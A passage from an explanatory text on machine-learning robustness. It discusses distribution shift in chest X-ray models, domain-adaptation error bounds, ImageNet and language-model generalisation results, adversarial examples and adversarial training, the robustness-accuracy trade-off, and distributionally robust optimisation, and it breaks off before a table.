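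- In label shift, *P*(*Y*) changes but *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays the same. Pneumonia is more common at the new hospital, but X-rays of pneumonia look the same there, and so do X-rays without it.
- In concept change, *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes because the rule that connects images to answers is different. With Mount Sinai's loose labelling, for example, the same picture could be positive there and negative at a stricter hospital.

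Label shift also changes *P*(*Y*|*X*), even when the definition of pneumonia stays the same. Suppose an X-ray has a shadow that is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The probability that this patient has pneumonia is 11% at the NIH prevalence and 84% at the Mount Sinai prevalence. A model trained on NIH data that returns 11% for this image at Mount Sinai greatly underestimates the probability, although it may still rank the patients correctly.

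The AUC measures only how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. The higher prevalence at Mount Sinai therefore cannot by itself explain why the NIH model's AUC fell there. Either the images of ill or healthy patients looked different, or the labels meant something different. A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct the model's probabilities for label shift without retraining, but better image reading will not help if the new users define pneumonia differently.

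Real shifts often combine the three kinds. Freiesleben and Grote's COVID-19 example of label shift is closer to concept change by the definitions above, because the symptoms changed too.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what can be guaranteed when the source of the data changes. A domain in their sense is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the answers. Let *e*₁(*h*) be the error rate of a model *h* in the domain where it was trained and *e*₂(*h*) its error rate in a new domain. Their simplest bound is

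*e*₂(*h*) ≤ *e*₁(*h*) + *d*₁ + *r*,

where *r* is how often the two domains' rules give different answers, which is where concept change enters. The term *d*₁ measures how far apart the inputs are. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of inputs.

This bound gives no information about the error on the X-rays, because *d*₁ is nearly 2 and an error rate cannot exceed 1. A network could tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time, so the set of images it attributes to NIH has a probability near 1 at NIH and near 0 at Mount Sinai. Ben-David and colleagues add that *d*₁ cannot be accurately estimated from a finite sample.

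Their main bound counts only the differences that could matter to the models under consideration. Let *H* be the set of all models that the training procedure might return. Any two of them disagree on some share of the inputs, and *D* is the most that this share can differ between the two domains. The other new quantity, λ, is the lowest total of *e*₁ and *e*₂ that any single model in *H* achieves. Then

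*e*₂(*h*) ≤ *e*₁(*h*) + *D* + λ.

Estimating *D* requires inputs from both domains but no answers. (The full theorem has a further term for the sampling error in that estimate, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Suppose the filter misclassifies 10% of the group's email and *D* is 0.08. Suppose also that another filter in *H* misclassifies only 3% of the group's email and 4% of the new user's, so λ is 0.07. On the group's email, the two filters disagree at most 13% of the time, because at least one must be wrong whenever they differ. On the new user's email, they disagree at most 8 percentage points more often, or at most 21% of the time. The other filter misclassifies 4% of that email, so the first misclassifies at most 25%, which matches the formula's 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.07.

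The bound helps only if λ is small, and nobody can check that without answers from the new domain. For example, a new user might receive the same kind of email as the group but want exactly the messages that the group regards as spam. *D* is then zero, but a filter that was perfect for the group is wrong every time. Only λ reflects the failure. It equals 1, because any filter's error rates for the group and for the new user add up to 1. Ben-David and colleagues rule this out by assuming that users generally agree on what spam is. The corresponding assumption for X-rays is that both hospitals mean roughly the same thing by pneumonia.

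*D* must also be small, but for large neural networks it often is not. Suppose *H* includes a network that detects which hospital an image came from and a model that always gives the same answer. The two agree on almost every image from one hospital and disagree on almost every image from the other, so *D* is close to 1. Adding models to *H* can only lower λ, since there are more candidates for a good joint model, but it can only raise *D*. With *D* this large, the bound is uninformative about the NIH model, but that does not mean the model will fail on new data. Its AUC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai.

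A few labelled examples from the new domain reduce the dependence on these assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues train on a weighted mixture of the two errors, α*e*₂ + (1 − α)*e*₁, and derive the best weight from *D* and the sizes of the two samples. When they tested this on classifying opinions in text, intermediate weights did better than using only the old data, only the new data, or weighting every example equally.

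### Whether robustness is more than generalisation

Freiesleben and Grote hold that robustness cannot be reduced to generalisation or extrapolation. If they are wrong, the glossary definition's remarks on stability and deviation are redundant, because its opening clause is enough to define robustness.

A model generalises in the ordinary sense if it has low error on new data from the training distribution, whereas it is robust if its performance holds up when the distribution changes. These are different properties, because a model can have the first without the second. For example, the model that Zech and colleagues trained on a skewed mixture of data from two hospitals did well on new data from that mixture but poorly on data from Indiana.

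Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons for distinguishing robustness from generalisation, even in the wider sense of generalisation to data from another distribution.

They argue that out-of-distribution generalisation has no clear conditions of success. It is not settled which distribution the model must generalise to, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or whether the model must first do well on in-distribution data. But robustness was just as vague, as they complain at the start of their paper, until they supplied its four parts. Anyone could define out-of-distribution generalisation using the same parts. One term now has a better definition, but that does not show that the two terms refer to different things.

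They also point out that out-of-distribution generalisation concerns only performance, whereas predictions and explanations can be robust too. This is their best reason, since an explanation can be unstable even when the model generalises. However, it does not support the glossary definition, which requires only performance to be stable.

Freiesleben and Grote's last reason is that robustness is causal. A claim of robustness concerns what would happen if someone changed the modifier, so it can guide developers who want to improve a model. Yet they also write that any distribution shift can be described as an intervention in the process that generates the data. If so, a claim about generalising to Mount Sinai is causal in the same way. Researchers would test both claims by comparing the same two scores.

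A simpler difference is that generalisation concerns how well a model performs, while robustness concerns how much its performance changes. A model that is equally bad everywhere is stable but generalises poorly. Freiesleben and Grote come close to this distinction when they call robustness relative to the model's initial state, but they do not use it to separate robustness from out-of-distribution generalisation. The difference narrows once a claim of robustness includes a minimum score. A model that meets the minimum at every hospital in the range also generalises to those hospitals, and robustness adds only a limit on how far the score may move from its value at the original hospital.

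Freiesleben and Grote conclude that extrapolation is at most one type of robustness. Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the region that the training data cover, such as a 90-year-old patient when all the patients in the training data were under 70. They argue that it requires *P*(*Y*|*X*) to stay the same, so that only the inputs are new. Robustness has no such requirement, since label shift changes *P*(*Y*|*X*).

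A model may need to extrapolate even when nothing has shifted. Freiesleben and Grote allow that extrapolation includes inputs from the training distribution that happen to be missing from the training data. They also concede that how to define the region covered by the training data is controversial. One candidate is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, a new image from the same hospital as the training images may well lie outside it. Predicting for that image would be extrapolation, but if the hospital, patients and equipment have not changed, there is nothing for the model to be robust to. Extrapolation and robustness overlap, but neither contains the other.

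Many changes in *P*(*Y*|*X*) make every fixed model fail. A model that receives only the image gives the same output for the same image, so it cannot be right both before and after the correct answer changes. A critic could also raise this as an objection, but it does not undermine the argument, because finding that no model is robust to a complete reversal of the labels still answers a question about robustness. A model can be robust to smaller changes. If the prevalence rises from 10% to 12%, for example, its accuracy may easily stay within its tolerance.

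### The re-collected ImageNet test set

Theory does not settle how much performance models lose under natural shift in practice, or whether an ordinary test can predict that loss. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes of objects and animals. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, to reproduce the original. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) then evaluated 204 existing models under 213 test conditions, including ImageNetV2 and six other natural shifts.

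Among the 204 were 78 standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special attempt to make them robust. All 78 were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. Bad labels are an unlikely explanation, because people had checked the images thoroughly and human accuracy was similar on both sets. The result makes the two meanings of "beyond the training data" harder to separate, because even a deliberate attempt to reproduce the original source produced a different distribution, at least as measured by model accuracy.

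The losses were also regular. Taori and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the original, with both converted to log odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The standard models lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an *r*² (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) of 1.00 to two decimal places. The *r*² was 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. The original test scores therefore overestimated accuracy on new photographs but predicted very well which model would do best on them.

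This regularity complicates the comparison of models. Taori and colleagues give an example in which model A falls from 80% accuracy on the original test set to 75% on the shifted one, and model B from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted data, but A has lost much less. To separate robustness from accuracy, they compare each model with what the line predicts for it. Let acc₁ and acc₂ be a model's accuracy on the original and the shifted test set, and let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy of a standard model whose original accuracy is *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

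ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)).

Suppose standard models with 80% on the original test set reach 68% on the shifted one, and those with 90% reach 80%:

| | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 68% | +7 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 80% | −4 points |

The performance deviation in the glossary definition corresponds to the drop. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training technique does more than raise accuracy in general. But given these figures, someone choosing a model for the shifted data should still choose B.

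In addition to effective robustness, Taori and colleagues measure relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data that a technique causes. The two measures can have opposite signs. In one test, a model has to classify every frame correctly in a set of nearly identical video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but for those using ResNet-50, a common network design, average relative robustness was −8.5 points. The training had lowered their accuracy on the original frames so much that they did worse on the difficult frames too.

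Most techniques meant to increase robustness did little or nothing to improve it under natural shifts, even when they worked against artificial changes to the images. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small and unreliable. Two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

The linear relationship between accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy on shifted data does not hold for every dataset. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on it, while above that level accuracy rose steeply, so the plot has a sharp bend. Effective robustness depends on the fitted line and thus on which models count as standard, so the same model can have a different value when the comparison group changes.

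### Whether the line still holds

Researchers now call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues documented it more widely. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that anyone who knows the line's slope and intercept can use a model's in-distribution accuracy to predict its accuracy on shifted data. Finding the slope and intercept requires first testing other models on labelled data from the new distribution.

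Recent work on images finds that the relationship survives but is weaker and less uniform than on ImageNetV2. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested more than 40 classifiers on 192,168 generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. They used an image generator with small add-on networks that gradually increase one property, such as the amount of snow or the resemblance to a cartoon. In this way they produced 14 kinds of shift, each at five levels of severity. Four of the models show how the order can change. The last two columns give accuracy on the generated pictures, averaged over the 14 shifts:

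| Model | ImageNet photographs | Generated, no shift | Generated, strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 93% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 91% | 72% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 90% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 87% | 81% |

ResNet-50 is almost nine points more accurate than ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs but no better under the strongest shift. The CLIP model, trained on captioned images, has the lowest score on ordinary photographs and the highest under the strongest shift. This comparison may be biased towards CLIP, because Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP in the filter that removed pictures in which the object was no longer recognisable. The generator may also bias the results, since its pictures may differ from photographs in ways unrelated to snow or cartoons.

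Among 16 models trained on ImageNet with labels, in-distribution accuracy was still related to accuracy on shifted images, and the relationship was statistically significant for most shifts and severities. But its strength and slope varied, so a line fitted for light snow would not correctly predict accuracy under heavy graffiti. The ranking of the models could also change with severity. For example, one standard vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, did better than the models it was compared with when images slightly resembled paintings, but worse when the resemblance was strong.

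The conclusions here also depend on whether robustness is measured by the drop or by effective robustness. The transformer DeiT3 was more robust than ConvNeXt by a measure based on the drop, but less robust after Dünkel and colleagues corrected for in-distribution accuracy. Larger DeiT3 models generally did better on shifted pictures, but the correction removed that advantage too, so their size brought no benefit beyond higher accuracy in general.

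In-distribution scores can fail to predict performance after a shift when the data come from several sources. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines provenance shift, in which the link between an example's source and its label changes, as in the skewed X-ray mixtures. The measure was accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Over five training runs, a model's in-distribution score did not reliably predict its score after the shift, but the size of the shift did. However, the runs differed only in their random seeds, so the models probably had similar in-distribution scores, which makes any relationship hard to detect. This is therefore weaker evidence against the line than a comparison of many different models would be.

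*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares possible predictors of a language model's loss on computer code outside its training distribution. In-distribution loss was a better predictor than the geometric properties of the model's internal representations. However, loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, and a measure that predicts loss well may not predict accuracy on a particular task.

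Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested such a task in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They took two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, and trained them further on 128 examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from one dataset, and the researchers then tested the models on seven others. The results for the largest model in each family, after training on the dataset SNLI, were these (chance is 50%):

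| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 are less than two points apart on in-distribution data. However, OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, while OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS, where OPT does no better than guessing. Someone who had tested for robustness only on SciTail would therefore have chosen OPT.

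Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that does better than expected on one shifted test set does so on others. At many points during training, they predicted the model's accuracy on each shifted set from its in-distribution accuracy and recorded the difference between actual and predicted accuracy. This measure is close to effective robustness, except that it compares one model with itself at different stages of training. The differences rose and fell together for some pairs of test sets and moved in opposite directions for others. The same pair could show opposite patterns in different models, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the patterns more consistent. These results come from one task and from models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test sets in their original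 training.

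## Robustness under adversarial conditions

The hospitals and datasets discussed so far differed from the training data for reasons that had nothing to do with the model's mistakes. An attacker, by contrast, picks a change because it makes the model fail. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make neural networks misclassify images, and much of the research on attacks has studied such adversarial examples since. (Attackers can also contaminate training data, but here the model is finished and only its inputs change.)

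### The worst version of each input

An ordinary test estimates the expected loss, E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], where E stands for the average. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, contrast this with the expected adversarial loss,

E[max ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)],

where the maximum runs over every change δ no larger than a limit ε. The average still covers ordinary images, so the attacker does not choose which X-ray arrives, only how to alter it. But the attacker chooses separately for each image and in view of the model. Two models tested on the same images with the same ε therefore face different altered images, whereas the X-rays at a new hospital are the same whichever model reads them.

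The most common limit applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. Another limit applies to the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Neither limit covers everything an attacker might do. Tsipras and colleagues also mention rotating and shifting the image, and say that the right set of changes depends on the domain.

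Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly in every version within the limit on alterations. If a model classifies 95 of 100 unaltered images correctly, but misclassifies at least one version within the limit for 40 of those 95, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered image is one of the versions.

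### Why small changes add up

In a linear model, tiny changes to many features can together reverse a prediction. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and predicts "pneumonia" if the total is above zero and "healthy" otherwise. For one patient with pneumonia, the total is 1.5. An attacker moves every feature by 0.02, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the total by only 0.002, but together they lower it by 2. The total is now −0.5, so the model predicts "healthy".

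The largest possible shift in a linear model's output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of features. With ten features of the same weight, it would be 0.02. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an X-ray has far more. Neural networks are not linear, but their output is often close to linear over short distances, so this arithmetic is a rough guide to them too.

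Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each feature moves up or down at random, independently of the others, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06. Overturning a total of 1.5 would take a shift about 24 times as large. Testing a model with random noise can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker would find.

### Local and global, tested and proved

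*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) calls a classifier robust at an input if it gives the same answer, right or wrong, for every input within distance ε. A classifier is "astute" at an input if it gives the right answer for every input within that distance. Both are local properties. The probability that a classifier is astute at an input drawn from the data distribution is a global property, which robust accuracy estimates. A model that answers "healthy" for every X-ray is robust at all of them but astute only at those of healthy patients.

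Robustness can be proved for the linear model. No change within the limit shifts the total by more than 2, so no such change can flip a prediction whose total is more than 2 away from zero. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that give each class a score. If no score can change by more than 1 within the allowed distance, and the correct class leads every other by more than 2, no attack within that distance can change the prediction. For large networks, it is difficult to establish how much the scores can change.

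Researchers mostly test robustness by attacking the model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that image. If all four fail, a fifth might still succeed, so tested robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Later attacks defeated many of the early defences. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed against a particular defence, and it lists some models with proved robustness, though most of its entries have only been tested.

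### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train on attacked images. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, as a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E[max ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the average is now over the training data. In practice the procedure alternates between attack and repair:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
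2. Calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value leaves the permitted range, bring it back to the edge. Repeat this several times.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with a new batch.

The attack has to be repeated throughout training because the model's weak points change with its parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that the common choice of ten attack steps means each training step requires nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack finds a bad version of each image, but not necessarily the worst, so training a model this way does not prove that it is robust.

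A widely used variant, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty when the predictions for the unaltered and attacked versions differ. Developers can adjust the weight of the penalty to choose how much accuracy on unaltered images to risk for robustness.

### How far image classifiers have come

In a comparison of image classifiers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all models without adversarial training.

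The best results on RobustBench come from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They took networks that had already been through adversarial training and suppressed small variations in the networks' internal features, which an attacker could exploit but which carried little information. On CIFAR-10 this raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%, with clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones in July 2026, when these were still its highest scores:

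| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so unlisted methods may do better. Attacks lower the best listed model's accuracy by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 17 on ImageNet, where the limit on changes to the image is only half as large. The definition by Doyle and colleagues requires deviations to be minimal, and few readers would call either of these minimal.

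Each robust accuracy also applies to only one perturbation limit. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network at several limits. It was 94.2% on clean images, 89.0% at 1/255, 82.6% at 2/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. If a drop of up to six points from clean accuracy is tolerated, this network is robust at 1/255 but not at the higher limits.

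Larger models and more data improve adversarial robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million artificially generated CIFAR-10 images and reached 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record. They estimated from many smaller training runs that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% regardless of computing power. Even approaching that level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

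They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. In this small study, roughly a tenth of all attacked test images no longer fitted their original labels, so human accuracy would also level off near 90%. An attack at 8/255 can change an image of a blurry horse so much that people no longer see a horse, but the benchmark still counts any other answer as an error. The benchmark therefore allows slightly larger changes than it should for the claim it is meant to test, and 100% accuracy is the wrong goal on this dataset. Language models can also be misled by inputs crafted for the purpose.

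### The argument that robustness costs accuracy

The table also shows a second gap, between the clean accuracy of robust models and that of ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues argue that some such loss may be unavoidable. They construct a classification task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and prove that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on it. Their argument rests on four premises:

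1. One feature is strong but imperfect. It equals the right answer, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases, and the opposite in the rest.
2. Many other features are weak individually but almost perfect together. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each varying around 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single one points to the right class only about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right in 99.9% of cases.
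3. The attacker can move every feature by 0.06. This turns an average of 0.03 into −0.03, so that the weak features now point to the wrong class. The strong feature barely moves.
4. Nothing else in the input reveals the answer.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. A more accurate classifier has to follow the weak features in some of the 5% of cases where the strong one is wrong. If its accuracy is 99%, it is wrong in at most 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5%.

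In the other 95% of cases, where the strong feature is right, the attacker can create the same conflict by reversing the weak features. The altered inputs are indistinguishable from genuine conflicts, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and is now wrong when it does. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's clean error is *e*, robust accuracy is at most *ep*/(1 − *p*). With the same *p* and a clean accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%.

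The result holds for every classifier, even with unlimited training data, but it does not show that photographs are like this. As evidence that they are, Tsipras and colleagues report that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were few, notably on handwritten digits, but lowered it on the full datasets. They expect ordinary networks to rely on predictive but fragile features, and to lose accuracy when robust training removes them.

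### Replies and recent evidence

Yang and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it applies to common image datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images from different classes were 0.212 apart. Changes to an image are usually limited to 0.031, so changing both images could reduce that distance by only 0.062. Classes in the other three datasets they examined were also well separated, once the researchers had set aside a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

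If classes are at least 2*r* apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for changes smaller than *r*. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. An altered input is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap, so no such rule exists. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" for neural networks and image classification.

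That conclusion goes further than their measurements. They measured distances between collected images, and the whole population may contain closer pairs. The ideal rule also requires knowing every possible image of each class, and its existence does not mean training can find it. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this: even if a perfect robust classifier exists, real models may depend on fragile features for their accuracy. The dispute is about whether better training could replace those features with sturdier ones without reducing accuracy.

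Some of the cost does appear to come from poor generalisation. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the study by Yang and colleagues classified about 93% of its own training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of new ones. They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. For a TRADES network that reads house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and plain adversarial training became slightly less robust. (The attack in these tests was weaker than AutoAttack.)

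Methods that use additional unlabelled images have also improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images for which an attack could change the model's prediction with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness but could improve clean accuracy. Their resulting method achieved a better balance than 14 earlier ones on three image datasets.

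Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a limit on how far the boundary between two classes moves when very flexible classifiers are made robust. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between the boundaries of the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth. A small distance doesn't guarantee similar accuracy, because many examples may lie between the two boundaries. The version of the theorem for finite data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit ε, that number would have thousands of digits.

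So far, no method has generally removed the loss of accuracy on clean images that comes with making a model robust. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and every one was less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. That comparison overstates the loss due to robustness, because the best ordinary models also differ in design and training data. Where Bunzel could match the network design exactly, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The loss varied widely, and one robust ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

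The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has also narrowed. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 averaged 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time, and those from 2024 were less than 14 points below. Better network designs account for part of this improvement. The trend does not establish whether the gap will ever close, but it is evidence against treating today's gap as the unavoidable minimum.

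Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% on attacked ones, while the best robust model has 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly meet regular street signs. However, an attacker would choose the sign where an error does the most damage, which lowers the threshold.

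### Most nearby inputs instead of all

For many uses, a guarantee against the worst change is more than anyone needs. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model stays right when the change to an input is random:

PR(*x*, γ) = Pr(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*),

where someone has to choose the distribution of δ, for instance uniform noise of at most γ per pixel value. The patient in the linear example shows how far this can differ from adversarial robustness. With a coin toss for the direction of each change, the prediction is practically certain to survive, although an attacker can overturn it at will. Random noise is a reasonable model of an imperfect sensor, but not of an opponent.

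*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilistic robustness produced by 13 training methods, using 229 models and seven image datasets. Some of the methods are forms of adversarial training, while others target probabilistic robustness directly, the simplest by adding random noise to the training images. Adversarial training generally gave the highest probabilistic robustness, and Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Training with noise preserved more accuracy on clean images but left models almost defenceless against strong attacks.

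Their probabilistic scores, however, cover only the images that a model classifies correctly without noise. They argue that keeping a wrong answer under noise is not meaningful robustness. That is a good reason to count such images as failures, but leaving them out favours models with low clean accuracy, which have fewer and probably easier images to defend. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy corrects for this. The last two columns below contain the results for one network design on CIFAR-10:

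| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PRBench score, noise up to 0.03 | Corrected, noise up to 0.03 | Corrected, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

With noise of up to 0.03, adversarial training has the best score in the benchmark's own column but the worst after the correction, nine points behind ordinary training. With noise four times as strong, it is well ahead of both alternatives in the table, though a network trained with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, is also competitive, with a corrected score of 79.6%. For a user who expects only mild random noise and no attackers, these figures favour training with noise, which took 3 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with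 30 for adversarial training.

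## Whether robustness to natural change and to attack is one property

Doyle and colleagues put natural shift and adversarial attack on one scale, treating an attack as a harder version of a natural shift such as a change of hospital. A model that copes with attacks should then also cope with new hospitals. If that were right, a hospital could find out how well an X-ray model will work on its patients by testing it on altered copies of old images, without collecting new ones.

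### The argument from the worst case

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A natural shift and an attack both replace the training distribution with another one. At a new hospital it consists of other patients' X-rays, and under attack it consists of altered copies of the old ones.
2. The attacker chooses the change that raises the model's loss the most.
3. No other change can raise the loss more than the worst one.
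4. A model that performs well under attack therefore performs at least as well under any natural shift.

Step 3 holds only for changes the attacker is allowed to make. With the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, these include faint noise and slight changes in brightness, but not swapping in a different patient. The attacker also can't make pneumonia more common, because every altered image keeps its answer and appears as often as before. A change of hospital is not one of the allowed changes, so it can do more harm than the worst of them.

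Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that the two closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at most 0.212 in any pixel value. With a limit of 0.106 or more, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can be right about both. But a new camera that brightens every picture by a fifth of the full range changes pixel values by 0.2. A limit that covers this camera therefore allows attacks that make a perfect score impossible.

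The set of permitted changes can be defined by something other than pixel values. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as a search within any such set, and lists alternatives such as limits based on what people can perceive. The argument holds for any of these sets that contains the natural change in question.

Even then, the argument guarantees only a minimum accuracy. A model that is 62% accurate under the worst permitted change is at least 62% accurate under any other permitted change. An ordinary model without this guarantee may be more accurate under the changes that actually occur, as PRBench found for mild random noise.

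### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method of training that treats both kinds of change as special cases of one problem. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training distribution *P*. The robust version minimises the worst average loss over all distributions *Q* within a chosen distance ρ of *P*:

min over θ of max over *Q* with *D*(*Q*, *P*) ≤ ρ of E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)],

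where θ stands for the model's parameters, *D* measures the distance between distributions, and the average is over examples from *Q*. With ρ = 0 this is ordinary training. With a larger ρ, the result depends on what *D* counts as near.

One kind of distance compares how much weight the two distributions give to each example. Suppose *Q* may make any X-ray up to 28.5 times as common as it is at NIH. If a model's loss is higher on every X-ray with pneumonia than on any without it, the worst *Q* makes every pneumonia image 28.5 times as common. This raises their share from 1.2% to 34.2%, the share at Mount Sinai. This worst case is a label shift, and training against it gives more weight to patients with pneumonia. But reweighting existing images can't produce an image from a new scanner.

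Another kind of distance, called a Wasserstein distance, measures how far examples have to move to turn *P* into *Q*. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, and no answer may change, the worst *Q* consists of the training images, each with the most harmful change allowed. The formula then becomes the one for adversarial training. If only the average movement is limited, the attacker can leave nine images in ten unchanged and change the tenth by ten times as much.

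Two imaginary models show that robustness under one distance doesn't imply robustness under the other. The first always answers "healthy". The second is right about every unaltered X-ray, but a tiny change to any image can make it wrong. The table gives their accuracy:

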